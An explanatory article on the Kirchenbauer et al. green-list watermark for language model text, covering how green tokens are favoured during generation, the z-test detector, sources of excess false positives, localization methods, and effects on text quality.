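# The green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer et al. (2023) for language model text

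## How does the watermark get into the text?

A text watermark is a pattern in a language model's output that readers do not notice but software can detect, so that the text can be identified as machine-written. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposed a way to add this pattern as the model generates text. Before each new word, a pseudorandom rule colours part of the model's vocabulary green and the rest red, and the software running the model makes green words more likely to be chosen. The colours look random, but the rule always produces the same ones from the same starting value, called the seed, so a detector can later recompute them and count the green words. Text written without the rule contains about as many green words as chance predicts, and watermarked text contains many more.

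The paper appeared in January 2023 and was later accepted by ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. It was one of six accepted papers, out of 1,865, to receive an outstanding paper award, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Strong Showing with 24 Papers and an Outstanding Paper Award*. The award committee praised the method as simple and novel in ICML's *Outstanding Paper Awards*. Later papers, such as *STAMP Your Content* (2025), call the scheme KGW, from the initials of its first three authors, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and Wen.

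### How a language model picks the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its vocabulary, the set of all tokens it can produce, typically holds 50,000 or more. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If l_k is the logit of token k, the probability of that token is

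$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_i e^{l_i}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Because of the exponential, adding a constant to a logit multiplies that token's weight. Adding 2, for instance, multiplies it by e², or about 7.4. The whole watermark rests on this.

The neural network outputs logits. Separate code then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Multinomial sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search extends several candidate continuations in parallel and keeps the one with the best overall score at the end.

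How freely a token can be chosen at a given position depends on the entropy of the distribution, which measures how widely the probability is spread. Shannon entropy is −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, in bits. An even choice among 50,000 tokens has an entropy of about 15.6 bits, while a choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 has about 0.08 bits. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog, and a stock line of code that loops over an array to sum it, as examples of low-entropy text. After the first few tokens, people and machines will both finish these in the same way, so it is hard to tell who wrote them. They are also hard to watermark, because a changed token would be obvious.

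Perplexity measures how hard a finished text is for a language model to predict. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the text's tokens, so a perplexity of 10 means that predicting each token was about as hard, on average, as picking among ten equally likely tokens. Researchers use perplexity as a rough measure of text quality, where lower is better.

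### Why mark the text during generation?

The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) treats watermarking as one of five methodologies. The alternatives include metadata, logging and after-the-fact detection.

After-the-fact detection trains a classifier to tell machine text from human text, without changing how the text is generated. Kirchenbauer and colleagues doubted that this could keep working, because a classifier relies on measurable differences between the model's writing and people's, and those differences shrink as models improve. They cited a finding that several methods built for GPT-2 already struggled with its successor, GPT-3. Small differences also lead to false accusations, which they expected to affect people whose prose is unusual, such as non-native speakers and writers who rely on software tools. Fairoze,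 Garg and Jha, who worked on a different, publicly detectable watermark, argue similarly that developers build generative models to be hard to tell from people, so a detector that looks only at the text should err more as they succeed. Consistent with this, OpenAI shelved its own text classifier in 2023 because of its low accuracy, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*.

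An alternative to watermarking is to log everything the model writes and look texts up in the log. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed this idea in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022, while he was on leave at OpenAI and working on a watermark there. He thought a log might have a place in high-stakes cases such as law enforcement. But answering queries about it could reveal how other people use the model. A log also cannot distinguish text that only the model would have produced from text that anyone might produce, such as a list of the first hundred primes.

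The Maryland group set five requirements for a watermark:

- Anyone can detect it without the model's parameters and without access to its API, the interface through which outside programs send the model requests. Detection is then cheap, and the detector can be open source even when the model is not.
- It works with a standard model, without retraining.
- A contiguous portion of the output is enough for detection, so the mark survives when someone pastes a passage into a longer document.
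- Nobody can remove it without changing a significant fraction of the tokens.
- The detector gives a rigorous statistical measure of confidence.

The scheme acts after the network has produced its logits and before the code picks a token, so the network does not need to be retrained.

### The hard rule: never use a red token

The idea of splitting a vocabulary to hide information is older than the green-list watermark. *Generating Steganographic Text with LSTMs* (Fang, Jaggi and Argyraki, 2017) describes a way for two people to exchange secret messages inside innocent-looking tweets and emails. (An LSTM is a type of neural network that was then standard for generating text.) The sender and receiver share a key that randomly sorts the vocabulary into bins, each standing for a short string of bits. To send a string, the sender's model must choose its next word from the matching bin. The receiver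 recovers the message by looking up each word's bin.

The restriction lowers the quality of the text. Fang and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 135 on tweets with a single bin, which carries no message. Perplexity rose to 191 with two bins, 381 with four and 833 with eight. Putting the ten most frequent tokens into every bin reduced the two-bin perplexity to 171, but those tokens carry no information, so the capacity fell from 1 bit per word to 0.65.

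A watermark has less to carry than a secret message. It only has to answer one question, whether this model wrote the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore needed just two sets, and they drew them afresh at every position. Their simplest version, the hard rule, goes like this for each new token:

1. Run the model on the text so far to get the probabilities of the next token.
2. Put the previous token through a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any input into a scrambled-looking number, and seed a random number generator with the result.
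3. With that generator, split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list of equal size.
4. Sample the next token from the green list, and never from the red.

With a vocabulary of 50,000, this rule bars 25,000 tokens at every step. Often that does no harm. For example, a sentence that could continue with "large", "big", "huge" or "vast" will usually have a suitable green option. The rule also provides very strong evidence that a text is watermarked. A person who writes without knowing the lists will pick a red token about half the time, so the chance of their writing 12 tokens in a row with no red ones is about 1 in 4,096.

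Forbidding red tokens causes trouble where there is only one good option. In much of the text that models learn from, "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama". Suppose the model has just written "Barack". The hash of that token fixes the split, and "Obama" has an even chance of being red. If it is red, the model has to continue with a much less likely token. The split depends only on the previous token, so under a given hash function, if "Obama" is red after "Barack" once, it is red after "Barack" in every text the model writes. The same problem affects any fixed phrase, idiom or line of code in which a token is red after the one before it.

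### The soft rule: give green tokens a head start

The soft rule keeps the hashing and the splitting but replaces the ban with a bonus. It has two settings. Gamma (γ) is the fraction of the vocabulary on the green list, which no longer has to be a half. Delta (δ) is a constant that the software adds to the logit of every green token before softmax. With G for the green list and R for the red, the new probability of a green token is

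$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{e^{l_k+\delta}}{\sum_{i \in R} e^{l_i} + \sum_{i \in G} e^{l_i+\delta}}$$

A red token has the same denominator, but its numerator is just e^{l_k}, without the bonus. So every green token's weight grows by a factor of e^δ, every red token's weight stays put, and the division brings the total back to 1. If green tokens together held a share g of the probability beforehand, their share afterwards is

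$$\frac{e^{\delta} g}{e^{\delta} g + (1-g)}$$

If γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, then e^δ is about 7.39. At a position with many reasonable continuations, roughly half the probability falls on green tokens before the watermark is applied. The formula then raises the chance of sampling a green token to (7.39 × 0.5) / (7.39 × 0.5 + 0.5), or about 0.88.

In the earlier "Barack" example, the model nearly always writes "Obama" whichever list the word is on. Suppose "Obama" has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01 is split evenly between the lists, 0.005 each. If "Obama" is red, only the green 0.005 gets the bonus, and it grows to about 0.037. The weights then add up to about 1.032, so the probability of "Obama" falls to 0.99 / 1.032, or about 0.96. If "Obama" is green, its probability rises slightly to about 0.994.

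If "Obama" is red, the bonus raises the chance of some other token from 1 in 100 to about 4 in 100, and with a fixed hash this happens after every "Barack". "Obama" is still by far the most likely token, whereas a ban would rule it out. The position also adds hardly anything to the watermark, because "Obama" is equally likely to be green or red and the bonus barely changes how often it appears. The signal has to come from places where the model had a real choice, and Kirchenbauer et al. rely on most passages having enough of them.

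Delta (δ) sets how strongly the watermark favors green tokens. At δ = 5, the total probability of green tokens in the first example would rise from 0.5 to 0.993, and as δ increases further, the soft rule approaches the hard one. In the guide to the code released with the paper, Kirchenbauer (2023) recommends values between 0.5 and 2 for normal use, and a lower value if text quality suffers. Models that put most of their probability on a few tokens, as models trained to follow instructions tend to, may need a higher value.

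Gamma matters less. A smaller green list makes green tokens rarer in ordinary writing, so the watermark can increase their share by more. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the watermark raises a green share of 0.25 to about 0.71, a gain of 46 percentage points, compared with 38 when γ is 0.5. The guide suggests 0.25 as a default but calls the advantage minor and any value from 0.25 to 0.75 reasonable.

The bonus's effect depends on the decoding method. Under greedy decoding, a green token replaces a red top choice only if its logit is within δ of the red token's. At δ = 2, the green token needs at least about 1/7.4 of the red token's probability. "Obama", with a probability of 0.99, has no such rival and is always chosen. Beam search can embed the watermark more strongly because it compares whole sequences and can accept a slightly worse token now for a greener continuation later, which Kirchenbauer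 et al. describe as ironing the watermark in.

Aaronson's design for OpenAI leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and replaces the random draw with a pseudorandom one, using a key that only OpenAI holds. For example, among equally likely tokens, the software would choose the one with the highest value of a secret function computed over short runs of consecutive tokens. To a user without the key, the choices look like ordinary sampling, but OpenAI can add up the function's values over a text and see that the total is too high for chance. The soft rule departs from ordinary sampling because it makes some tokens more likely than the model would, but it is easy to add to any model that exposes its logits, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the full scheme.

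Aaronson reported a working prototype that needed a few hundred tokens for a reasonable signal, and hoped to see it in future GPT releases. According to Information Age, OpenAI held back its text watermark because people could get around it. The company extended its provenance work to text only in an October 2026 update to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), in the EU, to comply with the AI Act.

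### Rebuilding the lists without the model

The language model is needed to generate marked text, but a detector can check the text without the model or the prompt. The green and red lists at each position depend only on the previous token, which is visible in the text, and on the hash function, the random number generator and γ. The detector breaks the text into tokens, hashes each one to redraw the lists for the next position, and checks whether the next token is green. It then uses a z-test to compare the number of green tokens with the number expected by chance. If it has only an excerpt, it cannot score the first token, because that token's list depended on something outside the excerpt, but it can score the rest.

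The detector must use the same set-up as the generator. *WaterJudge* (2024) lists the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the hash function as the essential parts, and notes that models with a common tokenizer could use one convention, so that a single detector would work for all of them. Kirchenbauer's guide warns that the type of hardware matters too, because graphics processors and ordinary processors have different random number generators, and a detector on the wrong type would draw the wrong lists.

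Detection does not require delta, so an operator can use a larger delta for prose than for code, or turn the watermark on only for a user who behaves suspiciously, without changing the detector.

The operator also decides who can run the detector. In public mode, the operator publishes the hash function and the random number generator, so anyone, such as a social media platform or a teacher, can test a text. People who want to evade detection can also run the test and look up which tokens are red. In private mode, the operator adds a secret random key to the hash using a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The function can combine the key with one preceding token or several, which affects how well the watermark survives edits and how hard it is for outsiders to work out the lists. Keeping the lists secret makes the watermark harder to remove, but outsiders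 then have to send a text to the operator's API to check it. If that API is public, Kirchenbauer and colleagues say the operator must watch for people who submit many small variants of the same text to work out the lists.

The default key in the released code is 15485863, the millionth prime number. The guide advises against reusing it in a real deployment because doing so would make the watermark public, even if it was meant to be private.

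## How does the detector decide, and can its p-values be trusted?

After the detector redraws the lists and counts the green tokens, it uses a hypothesis test to decide whether the count is too high to be due to chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the text was written without knowledge of the red-list rule. This covers human writers and every language model that does not use this watermark with this key, so a low count does not show whether a person or some other model wrote the text.

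### From a green count to a z-score

A writer who knows nothing of the lists lands on a green token with probability γ each time. So the test treats T tokens as T independent tosses of a coin that comes up green with probability γ. One toss has mean γ and variance γ(1−γ), and T tosses have mean γT and variance Tγ(1−γ). The z-score is the surplus of green tokens divided by the standard deviation:

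$$z = \frac{|s|_G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

where |s|_G is the number of green tokens in the text s. For large T, the central limit theorem makes z roughly normal, and the p-value is the area under the normal curve to the right of the observed z.

The paper mostly uses a threshold of z > 4, which under the normal curve gives a nominal false positive rate of about 3×10⁻⁵, or 1 in 32,000. Under the hard rule every token is green and γ is 0.5, so the formula reduces to z = √T, and 16 tokens are enough to reach 4. The soft rule lets some red tokens through, so the text has to be longer. With 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, chance predicts 100 green tokens with a standard deviation of about 7.1, which puts the threshold at about 128 green tokens.

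Delta does not appear in the formula, so it cannot change how unmarked text scores. A more complex statistic on the same data would help little. Each token is either green or not, so tests that compare a whole distribution with the expected one reduce to the green count, as *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) points out.

A p-value of 3×10⁻⁵ is the probability that the detector flags an unwatermarked text, though it is easy to misread as the probability that a flagged text is unwatermarked. A university that ran the test on a million unwatermarked essays would expect about 32 flags even if every assumption above held exactly.

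### The example in the paper's first figure

The paper opens with a passage from OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, marked with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. It contains 28 green tokens where chance predicts 9. Since 9 is a quarter of 36, T must be 36, and

$$z = \frac{28 - 9}{\sqrt{36 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}} = \frac{19}{2.6} \approx 7.3$$

The caption gives the probability of this happening by chance as about 6×10⁻¹⁴. The area under the normal curve beyond 7.3 is about 1.3×10⁻¹³, which is the same order of magnitude. But a count out of 36 is not normal. It follows a binomial distribution, and the exact probability is

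$$\sum_{k=28}^{36} \binom{36}{k}\, 0.25^{k}\, 0.75^{36-k} \approx 4.6\times 10^{-11}$$

That is nearly 800 times the printed figure. When γ is below one half, the binomial is skewed, with a long right tail. Here the count can fall at most 9 below its mean but can rise as much as 27 above it. The normal curve is symmetric, so it falls off too quickly on the right.

A chance of 1 in 22 billion is still overwhelming evidence, so the conclusion about this passage doesn't change. The direction of the error matters more than its size, because it makes unmarked text look more suspicious than it is. With γ = 0.25, the error persists at ordinary lengths. In a 200-token text, z exceeds 4 when at least 75 tokens are green, and the exact probability of this is about 6×10⁻⁵, twice the nominal rate. With γ = 0.5, the threshold is 129 green tokens, and the exact probability is about 2.5×10⁻⁵, slightly below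 the nominal rate.

### What a few hundred texts can show

Kirchenbauer and colleagues report no false positives on human text in any of the twelve runs in their main error table, although the table's caption puts the maximum at one per run. Each run used about 500 texts of about 200 tokens. With 95% confidence, a run of that size with no false positives rules out only rates above about 0.6%, which is almost 200 times the nominal rate of 3×10⁻⁵. Bounding the rate at the nominal level with the same confidence would take about 95,000 texts with no false positives. Pooling the runs would help little if they shared human texts, because δ doesn't affect how those texts score.

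Small samples are more informative at looser thresholds, where more false positives are expected. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models*, ran the z-test on 500 unmarked texts. It flagged 12 (2.4%) at a nominal rate of 1% and 56 (11.2%) at a nominal 10%. The excess at 10% is well within chance, but a test that really erred 1% of the time would flag 12 or more texts in only about one in 200 such samples. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) reports that a variant of the green-list scheme flagged 2% of 300 unmarked texts at a nominal 1%, or six texts where three would be expected. This result is weak evidence by itself, because chance alone would produce six or more about 8% of the time.

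Wu and colleagues, who have a rival scheme called DiPmark to promote, attribute the excess false positives to the normal approximation. This explanation is less convincing than their count. Their example is a text with 57 green tokens out of 100 at γ = 0.5, for which the z-test gives a p-value of 0.08 and their own statistic gives 0.37. The exact binomial probability is 0.097, so the z-test is far closer. Their figure comes from a safe but loose upper bound, which is why their statistic flagged only 13 of the 500 texts at a nominal 10%. For texts of 260 tokens at γ = 0.5, which they used in other detection tests, the normal approximation would raise a nominal 1% false positive rate to only about 1.1%, so something else must account for most of the excess, if it is real.

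### Repeated pairs are not fresh evidence

Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) found the likely cause in a much larger experiment, reported in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*. They took 100,000 texts from Wikipedia in several languages, cut each to 256 tokens, and ran the detector under 10 keys, with γ = 0.25. This gave a million tests on unmarked text for each context width h, the number of preceding tokens that the hash uses. The z-test flagged far more texts than its nominal false-positive rates allow, and the p-values were not uniformly distributed, although they should be when the null hypothesis is true.

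Under the coin-toss model, every token is a new toss. But with h = 1, a pair of tokens gets the same color every time it occurs, so if it occurs 60 times, the detector counts one toss 60 times.

Suppose a 256-token article contains a long list, and one pair of formatting tokens accounts for 60 of the 256 positions. The other 196 positions contribute about 49 green tokens. If the repeated pair happens to be green, the total is 109 where the test expects 64, and z is 6.5. The test reports a p-value of about 4×10⁻¹¹. But a quarter of all keys make that pair green, so the real chance of such a score is about one in four. In general, if distinct pair i occurs n_i times, the variance of the green count over the choice of key is

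$$\gamma(1-\gamma)\sum_i n_i^2$$

while the z-test uses γ(1−γ)Σn_i. The two agree only when nothing repeats. In the example, the true standard deviation is almost four times the one in the formula.

Real texts can give even more misleading p-values than this invented one. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues show an ordinary article about a genus of insects, in which the same formatting tokens keep recurring. With h = 2, it gets a p-value of about 10⁻²¹. Taken at face value, that is stronger evidence of a watermark than the p-value for the marked passage in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' first figure.

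Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues first replaced the z-test with an exact binomial test, which removes the error from skew. This narrowed the gap between the nominal and measured false-positive rates but did not close it. They then scored each sequence of h + 1 tokens (a token and the h tokens before it, which determine its green list) only the first time it occurs. With both changes, the measured rates matched the nominal ones at every context width they tried except h = 0, where the whole text uses one green list and the test still slightly understates the false-positive rate. They also tried a stricter rule that skips a token whenever its context has appeared before, but this discards more tokens and so detects less marked text.

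Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already proposed the second repair in their original paper. They suggested counting a repeated pair, such as "Barack Obama", only once and leaving later occurrences out of both the green count and T. They expected this to help detection as well. A repeated phrase is usually one the model could hardly avoid, so when its second token is red, every repetition lowers the score of marked text. But they did not use the rule in their main experiments, and their claim that false positives are statistically improbable regardless of a person's writing habits does not hold for the plain z-test.

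They also suggested hashing more of the preceding tokens, since long sequences repeat less often. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues found that this brings the z-test closer to its nominal rates, but h, the number of tokens hashed, would have to be well above 8 for reliable p-values. A context that wide makes the watermark easier to break by editing, so counting each sequence once is the better fix.

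### One key for every text

Counting each pair once corrects for repetition within a text, but not for pairs that are common across texts, such as "of" followed by "the". These pairs keep the same color for as long as the operator keeps the key. If the key makes more than its share of common English pairs green, the green count will tend to be slightly too high across all English prose.

Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) warn in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* that this bias can make p-values too low or too high even after the detector drops repeats. A small bias matters more in longer texts. Suppose a key turns 50.5% of scored tokens green in ordinary prose instead of 50%. The average z-score then rises by 0.01 × √T, where T is the number of scored tokens. For 256 tokens the rise is 0.16, which hardly matters, but for 100,000 it is 3.2, most of the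 way to the threshold of 4.

Their remedy was to try 50 candidate keys on unmarked text for each combination of tokenizer and watermarking method, and keep the one whose p-values came closest to uniform. They then checked that nominal and measured rates agreed on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents, some as long as 100,000 tokens. This check covers only text that resembles the sample, so a key that gives nearly uniform p-values on encyclopedia articles might not do so on legal contracts or text in another language. In *ByteMark*, Wang and Li (2026) derive an exact distribution for the score of a detector that works on bytes instead of tokens and counts each distinct pair of context and byte once. In their experiments, however, they still set the thresholds from samples of human writing.

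*AutoMark* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026) relies on a guarantee about p-values instead of a check. It describes a system in which AI agents invent new watermarks, with rules meant to stop an agent from winning by flagging more human text. The first rule is that, for any fixed text, at most a fraction α of keys may give a p-value of α or less. Most published schemes meet this rule, but it only limits the average over keys, and an operator has only one key. The paper shows why this matters with a deliberately bad detector, which uses the key to sort the vocabulary into 100 classes and flags a text if its last token falls in the first class. Averaged over keys, it flags any given text 1% of the time, but with a key that puts the full stop in the first class, it flags nearly every text.

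So their second rule concerns the key in use. For any population of unmarked texts, at most a fraction β of keys may have a false positive rate above α. A detector that meets the first rule can meet the second if the operator divides its p-values by β, which for β = 5% means multiplying them by 20. This works because the corrected detector flags a text only when the original p-value is at most αβ, and for any unmarked text this happens with at most a fraction αβ of keys. The false positive rate, averaged over keys, is then at most αβ. If more than a fraction β of keys had a rate above α, the average would exceed αβ.

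For the green-list detector at z > 4, this correction would raise the threshold to about 4.7. In a 200-token text with γ = 0.5, the detector would need about 133 green tokens instead of about 128. That seems a small increase, but the argument works only if the original p-values meet the first rule, which requires both of the 2023 repairs. At looser thresholds, the correction can cause more watermarked text to be missed. When Gloaguen and colleagues applied the factor of 20 at a 1% false positive rate, their schemes detected on average 16 percentage points less paraphrased text than with the smallest correction that passed their tests. That smallest correction was a factor of at most 1.08 for all but one of the agents' 52 submissions. The established schemes in this comparison were Aaronson's, Google's SynthID and Meta's TextSeal, and only TextSeal passed without correction. The comparison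 did not include the green-list scheme, so the size of the correction it needs in practice is unknown.

### Marked passages inside longer documents

The detector described so far scores a text as a whole, which works badly when only part of the text is watermarked. For example, at γ = 0.5, a passage of 200 watermarked tokens with 160 green ones has a z-score of 8.5 on its own. If that passage is part of a 5,000-token document otherwise written by a human, the document has about 2,560 green tokens, compared with 2,500 expected by chance, and its z-score is only 1.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues left the best test for this situation as an open question.

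WinMax, from a 2024 follow-up by Kirchenbauer and others, scores each token and then searches all contiguous windows for the one with the strongest signal. A document of 5,000 tokens has about 12.5 million windows. At a nominal false-positive rate of 3×10⁻⁵ each, about 400 of them would exceed z = 4 by chance on average, most of them overlapping. To keep the risk for the whole document at 3×10⁻⁵, a crude correction divides the permitted error by the number of windows, which raises the threshold to about z = 6.9. The 200-token passage still scores well above this, but a shorter or more weakly watermarked one might not.

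*Query-Efficient Scan-and-Search Watermark Localization* (Wang, Ma and Ma, 2026) controls a different kind of error, the share of flagged tokens that are not marked. Its method, BELL, cuts the document into blocks and looks up the watermark signal for only some tokens, checking more where early results seem promising. It turns each signal into an e-value, a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 when there is no watermark. For a green-list mark with γ = 0.5, one could use 1.6 for a green token and 0.4 for a red one. BELL ranks the blocks by the product of their e-values and flags the largest group of top-ranked blocks whose products are all at least N/(αC), where N is the number of tokens in the document and C is the number in the flagged blocks.

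Wang and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected share of wrongly flagged tokens at or below α, even when the blocks are not independent. In one test, with a watermark other than the green list, BELL found 90% of the marked text after looking up 23% of the tokens, while WaterSeeker, an earlier method that first scans the whole document for suspicious regions, had to look up about 90% of them. That saving matters less for the green list, because looking up a token's color takes little more than a hash. The guarantee is more useful, but repetition can undermine it too. If the same pair occurs twice in a block, its e-value enters the product twice, and the average of the squared value is (1.6² + 0.4²)/2 = 1.36, which is above the limit of 1, so each pair must count only once within a block.

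## How much do entropy and text quality limit the watermark?

The detector relies on a surplus of green tokens, which the soft rule can produce only where several next tokens are plausible. Kirchenbauer and colleagues derived a sound formula for the surplus to expect in text of a given entropy. They also claimed that the watermark has a negligible impact on text quality, but whether that holds depends on δ, the model and the task.

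### Spike entropy and the guaranteed green count

To measure how far the probability is from being concentrated on a few tokens, the paper defines the spike entropy of a next-token distribution p:

$$S(p, m) = \sum_k \frac{p_k}{1 + m\,p_k}$$

The modulus m sets how much large probabilities lower S. The paper writes it as z, which is easy to confuse with the z-score. If one token has all the probability, S takes its lowest value, 1/(1+m). If N tokens share the probability equally, S is N/(N+m), which is close to 1 for a large vocabulary.

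Theorem 4.2 in the paper turns this into a prediction. Write α for e^δ, and set the modulus to

$$m = \frac{(1-\gamma)(\alpha-1)}{1+(\alpha-1)\gamma}$$

If the software samples T tokens at random from the marked probabilities, and their average spike entropy is at least S*, then the expected number of green tokens satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,|s|_G \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma\alpha T}{1+(\alpha-1)\gamma}\,S^{*}$$

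The proof looks at one token k at a time and supposes that it is green. Its new probability is αp_k divided by the total weight of all tokens, and that total depends on how the other tokens fall between the lists. Dividing by a quantity that varies gives, on average, at least as much as dividing by its average (this is Jensen's inequality). So the proof can replace the random split with an average one, in which a fraction γ of the remaining probability is green. The new probability of token k is then at least

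$$\frac{\alpha p_k}{1+(\alpha-1)\gamma+(\alpha-1)(1-\gamma)p_k}$$

Multiplying by γ, the chance that token k is green, and summing over the vocabulary gives the bound for one position. Summing these bounds over positions gives the theorem.

For fully predictable text, S* is 1/(1+m), and the bound simplifies to γT. Unmarked text is expected to contain the same number of green tokens, so there is no signal, however large δ is.

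Elsewhere the bound is somewhat too low. For an even choice between two tokens, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the theorem guarantees a green token with probability at least 0.64. The true probability is about 0.69, because both tokens are green a quarter of the time, both are red a quarter of the time, and otherwise the model picks the green one with probability 0.88.

The theorem also caps the variance of the green count at Tq(1−q), where q is the guaranteed green share. The proof of this cap works when γ is at least 0.5, but the cap can fail for smaller γ. At γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, a choice between two equally likely tokens has a variance of about 0.239 per token, slightly above the stated cap of 0.233.

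### A worked case

The paper applies the theorem to 200-token texts with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The modulus is then 0.76, and spike entropy ranges from 0.57 for fully predictable text to almost 1. About 500 texts from OPT-1.3B, a smaller version of OPT-6.7B, had an average of 0.807. The theorem therefore guarantees an expected count of

$$0.881 \times 200 \times 0.807 \approx 142.2$$

The average text actually had 159.5 green tokens. Both numbers are well above the roughly 128 that the detector needs to reach z = 4.

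For a text of exactly average entropy, the guaranteed count implies a miss rate of at most about 1.4%, while the observed average count implies about 5 in 10 million. The measured miss rate was 1.6%. Its closeness to 1.4% is a coincidence, because texts differ in entropy and the misses came from the predictable ones. The detector caught all 375 texts whose spike entropy was above the lowest quarter, so the eight or so misses must have been among the remaining 125, a miss rate of about 6% for that group.

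### Detection and perplexity on news text

In the main experiments, Kirchenbauer and colleagues cut the ends off news-like web texts and used OPT-1.3B to generate roughly 500 continuations per setting, each about 200 tokens long. They measured the perplexity of the continuations with a larger model, OPT-2.7B. The table combines their detection rates at z = 4 with the perplexities in the ICML version of the paper. "Sampling" means multinomial sampling, and "beams" means beam search with eight candidates.

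| γ | δ | Detected, sampling | Perplexity, sampling | Detected, beams | Perplexity, beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – | 5.1 | – | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 76.7% | 5.4 | 87.3% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 98.4% | 6.2 | 99.2% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 99.6% | 9.1 | 100% | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 72.9% | 5.5 | 81.9% | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 99.4% | 6.6 | 99.4% | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 100% | 10.7 | 100% | 1.3 |

With sampling, δ = 2 is the obvious compromise between detection and text quality. At γ = 0.5, raising δ from 1 to 2 removes most of the misses and increases perplexity from 5.4 to 6.2. Raising it to 5 improves detection by only about one more percentage point and increases perplexity to 9.1. Perplexity at δ = 2 is still about 20% higher than without the watermark. At δ = 1 it is only 6% higher, but the detector misses nearly a quarter of the texts at the z = 4 threshold. The AUC at δ = 1 is 0.985 despite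 these misses, because it averages over much looser thresholds.

Beam search seems to remove the trade-off if quality is measured by perplexity. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the average z-score passed 5 after only 35 tokens, and perplexity barely increased. But a perplexity of 1.2 means that OPT-2.7B could predict nearly every token, and very predictable text is often bad. In one of the paper's samples, which used ordinary sampling rather than beam search, the watermarked model was asked to continue a restaurant guide and kept repeating "Haley's, 77", yet the perplexity was only 1.48.

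That sample also had a z-score of 11.2, or about 179 green tokens, although its spike entropy of 0.62 guarantees an expected count of only about 109. The likely reason is that the plain z-test counts every occurrence of a repeated green pair, just as it does in human text. Repetition may therefore have raised some of the detection rates in the table, especially those for beam search, which is prone to it.

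The misses were of two main kinds. In some, the model had memorised its source. Given a prompt from a report on a rugby final, it reproduced the original article almost word for word, with or without the watermark. The spike entropy was 0.58, close to the minimum, and the z-score was −1.1. It is debatable whether this is a failure, since a person did write those words. In other misses, a template fixed most of the tokens. A hockey update that listed the same moment in a series of time zones had a z-score of 2.4, and a list of stock ratings had a z-score of 2.8.

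### What the theory says about quality

At either extreme of entropy, the watermark should not affect perplexity. If every token is equally likely, a random green list just picks some equally good tokens. If only one token is possible, the bonus changes nothing. The cost comes in between, and Theorem 4.3 is meant to limit it. As printed, the theorem lacks two minus signs, so the inequality points the wrong way. With the signs restored, it is

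$$-\,\mathbb{E}\sum_k \hat{p}_k \ln p_k \;\le\; \bigl(1+(\alpha-1)\gamma\bigr)\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Bigr)$$

where the average is over random green lists. The proof is short. A green token's probability grows by at most a factor of α, and a red token's does not grow at all, so on average no token gains more than a factor of γα + (1−γ), which is the factor in the theorem.

For γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, this factor is about 4.2. The two sides of the bound are logarithms of perplexity, although the paper calls them perplexities, so the bound is much weaker than it looks. Starting from a perplexity of 5.1, it would allow a rise to more than 900. The measured rise to 6.2 increases the logarithm by about 12%. The comparison is rough because a different model scored the text, but the evidence for good quality clearly has to come from experiments.

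The watermark changes the model's probabilities, even on average. In the earlier "Barack" example, the soft rule moves the probability of "Obama" from 0.99 to about 0.994 or 0.959, depending on its color. The average is about 0.977, so the chance of some other word rises from 1% to 2.3%. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues remark that the green-list watermark leaves the distribution of words unbiased when averaged over keys. They prove this for Aaronson's scheme, but it is not true of the green-list watermark. Adding a bonus to random tokens tends to flatten the distribution, because being red lowers a likely token's probability more than being green raises it.

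### Tests on real tasks

A slightly flatter distribution may do no harm in a news story, where many words would fit, but it matters more when a question has one right answer. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the effect on 50,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, using greedy decoding with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The watermark lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 37.4% to 33.6% for Google's FLAN-UL2 and from 29.6% to 25.9% for BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model.

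The paper describes this as a drop of less than 4 points, but it means that the models lost at least one in ten of their correct answers. The watermark was also too weak to detect, with average z-scores of only 0.4 and 0.3. The paper fairly calls the experiment something of a worst case, because the answers were 5 to 10 tokens long and, under greedy decoding, the watermark could only keep the model's first choice or replace it. Still, the result limits the argument that the soft rule spares facts, since it spares only those the model is very sure of, and a model can know an answer without being sure how to phrase it.

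Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues ran a broader test on Meta's LLaMA models, with two benchmarks each for question answering, mathematics and programming. With h = 1, the average score fell from 20.5 to 19.1 for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 25.3 to 24.0 for the 13-billion-parameter model, and from 32.6 to 32.2 for the 30-billion-parameter model. Aaronson's scheme changed the averages by 0.1 at most.

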